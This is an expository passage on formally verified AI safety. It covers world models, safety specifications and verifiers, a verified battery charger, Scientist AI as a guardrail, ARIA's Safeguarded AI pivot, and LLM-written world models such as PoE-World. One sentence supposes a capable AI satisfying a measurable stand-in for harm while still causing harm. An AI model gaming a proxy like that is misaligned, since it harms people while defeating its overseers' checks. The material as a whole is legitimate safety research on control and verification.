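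Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their internal activity. They then changed a readable feature in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary one. Changing the feature for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close the text with the other type. A similar edit to a feature for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, but the researchers suggest using the method on a large model for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception. This would avoid the need to make the whole model sparse.

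## Proposals to build AI around an explicit world model

Some researchers would leave the AI system opaque and put the structure in a separate model of the world that people can examine, rather than inside the system as the readable language models do. Before the system acted, software would use this model to predict the action's consequences and block the action if they fell outside agreed limits. A small version already works in simulation for a battery charger. An AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company would require a trustworthy model of bodies, people and markets.

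### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose adding three parts to an AI system:

- A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. It should also represent its own uncertainty. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that an action, or the policy by which the AI chooses its actions, meets the specification according to the world model. If it can't prove this outright, it may be able to put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

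Mobileye's distance rule for cars is a small example. Its world model describes how two cars brake in the worst case, its specification is that they must not collide, and its verifier is a formula for the safe distance.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to write a readable world model than a readable policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each kind could provide. A trained black-box simulator is Level 1, a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited is Level 3, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics is Level 4. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI doesn't strictly require a readable model, but they say the model should ideally be readable because people have to trust it.

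### A battery charger

In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues (2025) designed a charger for a common lithium-ion cell. Charging a cell faster usually wears it out sooner, and too much voltage or heat can be dangerous.

| Part | What it is in the charger | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for the chemistry and heat inside the cell | Yes |
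| Safety specification | Reach 90% charge within 80 minutes, at no more than 4.2 volts and 45 °C | Yes |
| Controller | Neural networks that set the charging current every 15 seconds | No |
| Verifier | A program that checks sequences of simulated measurements | Yes |

One of the equations models the cell's temperature as the resistance-capacitance model does a room's, with charging as the source of heat. The networks learned by trial and error in a simulator that solved all the equations. Training penalised lost capacity and, much more heavily, any breach of the voltage or temperature limit. These penalties discouraged breaches but did not rule them out, so the researchers still had to check the finished controller.

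They simulated 100,000 charges from random starting conditions. The simulated cells had small manufacturing differences, and some had lost up to 15% of their capacity. They converted each charge into a sequence of labels recording how full the cell was, on a 20-step scale, and whether it was within both limits. They then collected every distinct run of six consecutive labels and joined runs wherever the last five labels of one matched the first five of the next. This produced all the sequences from the simulations and some that had never occurred in them. The verifier checked that every sequence reached 90% in time without breaching a limit.

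The first controller, a single network, failed this check. The researchers then divided the starting conditions into eight groups by voltage and temperature and trained a network for each. The new controller passed. A statistical theorem then gives 99.9999% confidence that at least 99.956% of new charges will meet the specification, provided they come from the same mix of conditions.

This is weaker than the proofs about aircraft networks, which cover every input in a range. All 100,000 simulated charges met the specification, but the guarantee still allows up to one failure in about 2,250 charges, or 444 a day for a million cells charged daily. The controller that passed also charged up to 20 minutes faster than the standard method from some starting conditions, with about the same loss of capacity.

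Coppola and colleagues have not yet tested the controller on a physical battery. The guarantee assumes that a cell starts between 17 and 32 °C, so it does not cover a phone left in a cold car. The equations are also misspecified, because they include one form of ageing, the growth of a film on the electrode, but leave out lithium plating, a harmful build-up of metal that other researchers have tried to avoid when designing fast chargers.

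### Scientist AI

The battery charger depends on a single set of equations that researchers already trust. Yoshua Bengio, who also contributed to the guaranteed-safe proposal, wants a system that can work with many competing theories. He and his colleagues describe this system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. People could use it to speed up science, block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and research how to build smarter AI safely. To stop goals from emerging, its training objective would not depend on its effects on the real world, so training would not reward it for influencing events.

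Scientist AI would weight each theory by how well it explains the data. Suppose another AI system proposes a drug dose. One theory, with a weight of 0.9, gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and a second, with a weight of 0.1, gives a 30% chance. The weighted average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.031

or about 3%. A guardrail that blocked anything above 1% would stop the dose, while a system that used only the likeliest theory would allow it.

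People might not be able to read the theories. A large neural network would generate and weight them, and would itself remain opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of Bengio's approach, suggest favouring, though not requiring, theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. They place the approach at Level 2, where people test a learned model partly by checking whether it gives enough weight to theories from the scientific literature. An overseer might therefore receive a well-founded estimate of 3% without a reason that anyone could follow. In return, Scientist AI might be useful in areas where nobody has equations as good as those for the battery.

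### Who could write the model?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Most of the things people worry about AI harming are in such areas. Even with complete rules, Dickson says, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

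Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to model people without rules that predict what they will do. A world model can include uncertainty and treat a person as someone who might take any of a set of actions. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe whichever action the person takes. This can make the system too cautious to be useful. A car that had to stay safe whatever nearby pedestrians did could hardly drive past a pavement, because any of them might step into the road.

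They concede much of Dickson's point about starting conditions. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. People would have to infer those facts from data and allow for error, so the results would more often be probabilities than firm proofs. They also accept that, in engineers' long experience, verification has required a lot of highly specialised work, but they expect AI to take over much of it.

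They also argue that any AI able to threaten humanity must be able to reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only in the AI's own weights, where nobody could read or check it. And an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might propose.

Finally, they reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people see them. This is true, but it leaves out an advantage of testing. A car tested on a real road encounters ice and cyclists as they actually behave, including in ways that nobody thought to put in a model.

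Some useful guarantees need little biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, engineers only have to prove that the machine checks each order against the list correctly. But the list would not stop someone ordering a dangerous sequence that isn't on it. To judge an unfamiliar sequence, the verifier would need a model of how molecular structure causes disease, the kind of model the critics say nobody can write.

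### Harms the proof does not cover

Even a good model is sometimes wrong, and the risk adds up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, an AI system proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready. But the formula is only useful if ε is known, and nobody knows it for a model of an economy or a human body.

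Attackers can also exploit what the model leaves out. Some formally verified computer systems have been vulnerable to attacks on the physical properties of their hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal to extend proofs down to individual chips and sensors, which would close some of these gaps but require many more models.

The specification can have gaps too. The battery's specification limits voltage, temperature and charging time, but not wear. Training discouraged wear, but a controller could still wear out the cell early and pass the verifier's check. The researchers could easily add a limit on wear. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be much harder, because the effects of advice depend on countless facts and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable AI might satisfy the stand-in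 while still causing harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety face this difficulty, since developers always have to define what they want from a system. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. The first reply is only partly right, because people, unlike a verifier, can often recognise a harm that nobody defined in advance, as the pneumonia team did with asthma.

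### Competing with unrestricted AI

*Formal Verification is Overrated* also argues that this approach cannot compete with generally capable AI. A company that had to write a model and a specification for every new task could lose customers to one that released a general-purpose assistant.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most of the work comes at the start. Once people have written a specification and built the tools, they can check each new AI system against it with little extra work, whereas they must repeat thorough testing for every system. This would reduce *e*, the engineering cost per use, in the earlier break-even formula. The argument works better for batteries, which all need much the same limits, than for an assistant whose users keep giving it new kinds of task.

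Governments could also require safety guarantees from all AI developers. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, wants to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of medicines without them. Such a ban would remove the competitive disadvantage only in countries that enforced it.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, under Dalrymple, to win that kind of agreement. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would produce solutions with mathematical safety guarantees, and to show that it worked in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. If it did, governments and companies might agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In April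 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications.

Seven months later, Dalrymple stopped the programme's £18 million machine-learning part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to an update in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This undermines the original plan, since a gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can get equally powerful AI without one.

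In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now aims to make society more resilient by helping people verify important software and equipment. This reassessment is strong evidence for the objection about competition because it comes from the programme's own leaders. ARIA changed direction before finding out whether gatekeepers would work technically, so the change is not evidence that they would fail.

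The programme has so far produced mainly theory, tools and models. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, many of them on mathematical languages for combining different kinds of model. One application team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how those chains operate. It is now working with companies on products.

ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code used on millions of Android devices. Software is much easier to prove things about than medicine because a program's code already specifies what it should do at each step. Ammann points to an earlier US military programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* acknowledges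 that attackers have serious routes that the proofs don't cover, which defenders must protect in other ways.

### World models written by language models

The approach might become practical for more tasks if AI could write good world models cheaply. Several groups have tested this by asking language models to write world models as programs. WorldCoder, an early example, used a language model to write Python functions for each action's effects and reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planning with the finished program is efficient because it requires no further calls to the language model. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) used a search method to help a language model debug such programs. These early systems worked mostly on text games and simple grid worlds.

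Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, moved on to two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their language model writes hundreds of small rules, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The software turns each rule into a probability for every possible next state, raises that probability to the power of the rule's weight, and multiplies the results:

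*p*(next state) ∝ *p*₁^θ₁ × *p*₂^θ₂ × …

Suppose one rule, with weight 1, gives a 90% chance that a character moves left and a 10% chance that it stays put. Another rule, with weight 0.5, gives a 20% chance of moving left and an 80% chance of staying put. The products are 0.9 × √0.2 = 0.40 for moving left and 0.1 × √0.8 = 0.09 for staying put, so the combined chance of moving left is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.09), or about 82%. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions match what happens in the game, and the software deletes rules whose weights become very small.

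The researchers gave PoE-World and WorldCoder a demonstration of less than a minute for each game, followed by at most 3,000 steps of practice. They also tested altered versions of the games, with extra balls and opponents in Pong and a new layout in Montezuma's Revenge. Pong is played to 21, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, players score only if they collect a key.

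| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost badly at Pong, but it learned far more than WorldCoder from very little experience. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and let the character fly around the map. PoE-World also learned hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. It planned successfully in five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge with these constraints and in two of nine without them. The constraints hardly changed its accuracy at predicting the next frame, so testing only that accuracy would not have shown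 their value.

The program is far from accurate enough to support a safety guarantee. On randomly chosen frames of Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted the entire next frame correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. It also depends on a separate program to identify the objects on the screen, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust that program by hand for each game. Each rule is easy to read, but a reviewer would also have to work out how hundreds of weighted rules combine. The hospital readmission model with 4,000 terms had the same problem.

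Later projects have extended the idea to other environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 system that turns the written rules of a game into a Python program for planning, and other systems that represent websites as sets of states and permitted moves. *Code World Model* (2026) presents a hybrid in which a coding agent keeps track of a virtual world in code, while a learned video model generates the images.

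AI is making explicit world models easier to write where the rules already exist, or where it can quickly test its guesses by acting. Neither is usually true in biology or politics, where an experiment may take years or be unethical.

### Cheaper proofs

AI may save more work on proofs than on models, because a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves a machine's temperature error *x* every minute. To prove that the error always shrinks towards zero, an engineer can use the quantity *V* = *x*². After one minute it is (*x*/2)² = *V*/4, so one line of algebra shows that it falls by three-quarters whatever the starting error. For a neural network that controls a power grid, finding a suitable *V* could be very hard, but checking one would be much easier. Ammann wants AI to search for proofs and a small, trusted program to check them. The AI then doesn't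 have to be trustworthy, since the checker will reject a bad proof.

In November 2025, *Nature* published a paper by Hubert and colleagues on an AI system that writes formal proofs at the level of the mathematical Olympiad. Proofs about working software are a different challenge, because the effort has historically grown quickly with the size of the program. *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which an automated tool extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether AI can do this for critical industrial software, at a speed and scale that matter. The eight cybersecurity projects are meant to test this, and teams work in eight-week sprints so they can set more ambitious goals as AI improves.

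A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model, but not that the model matches the world. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, safety will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to review carefully. The programme is therefore also developing ways for a small team to review the work of many AI agents, for example by showing people hidden assumptions and unusual cases. If proofs had been easier to produce, the battery researchers could have checked many more controllers, but somebody would still have had to notice that the equations left out lithium plating.
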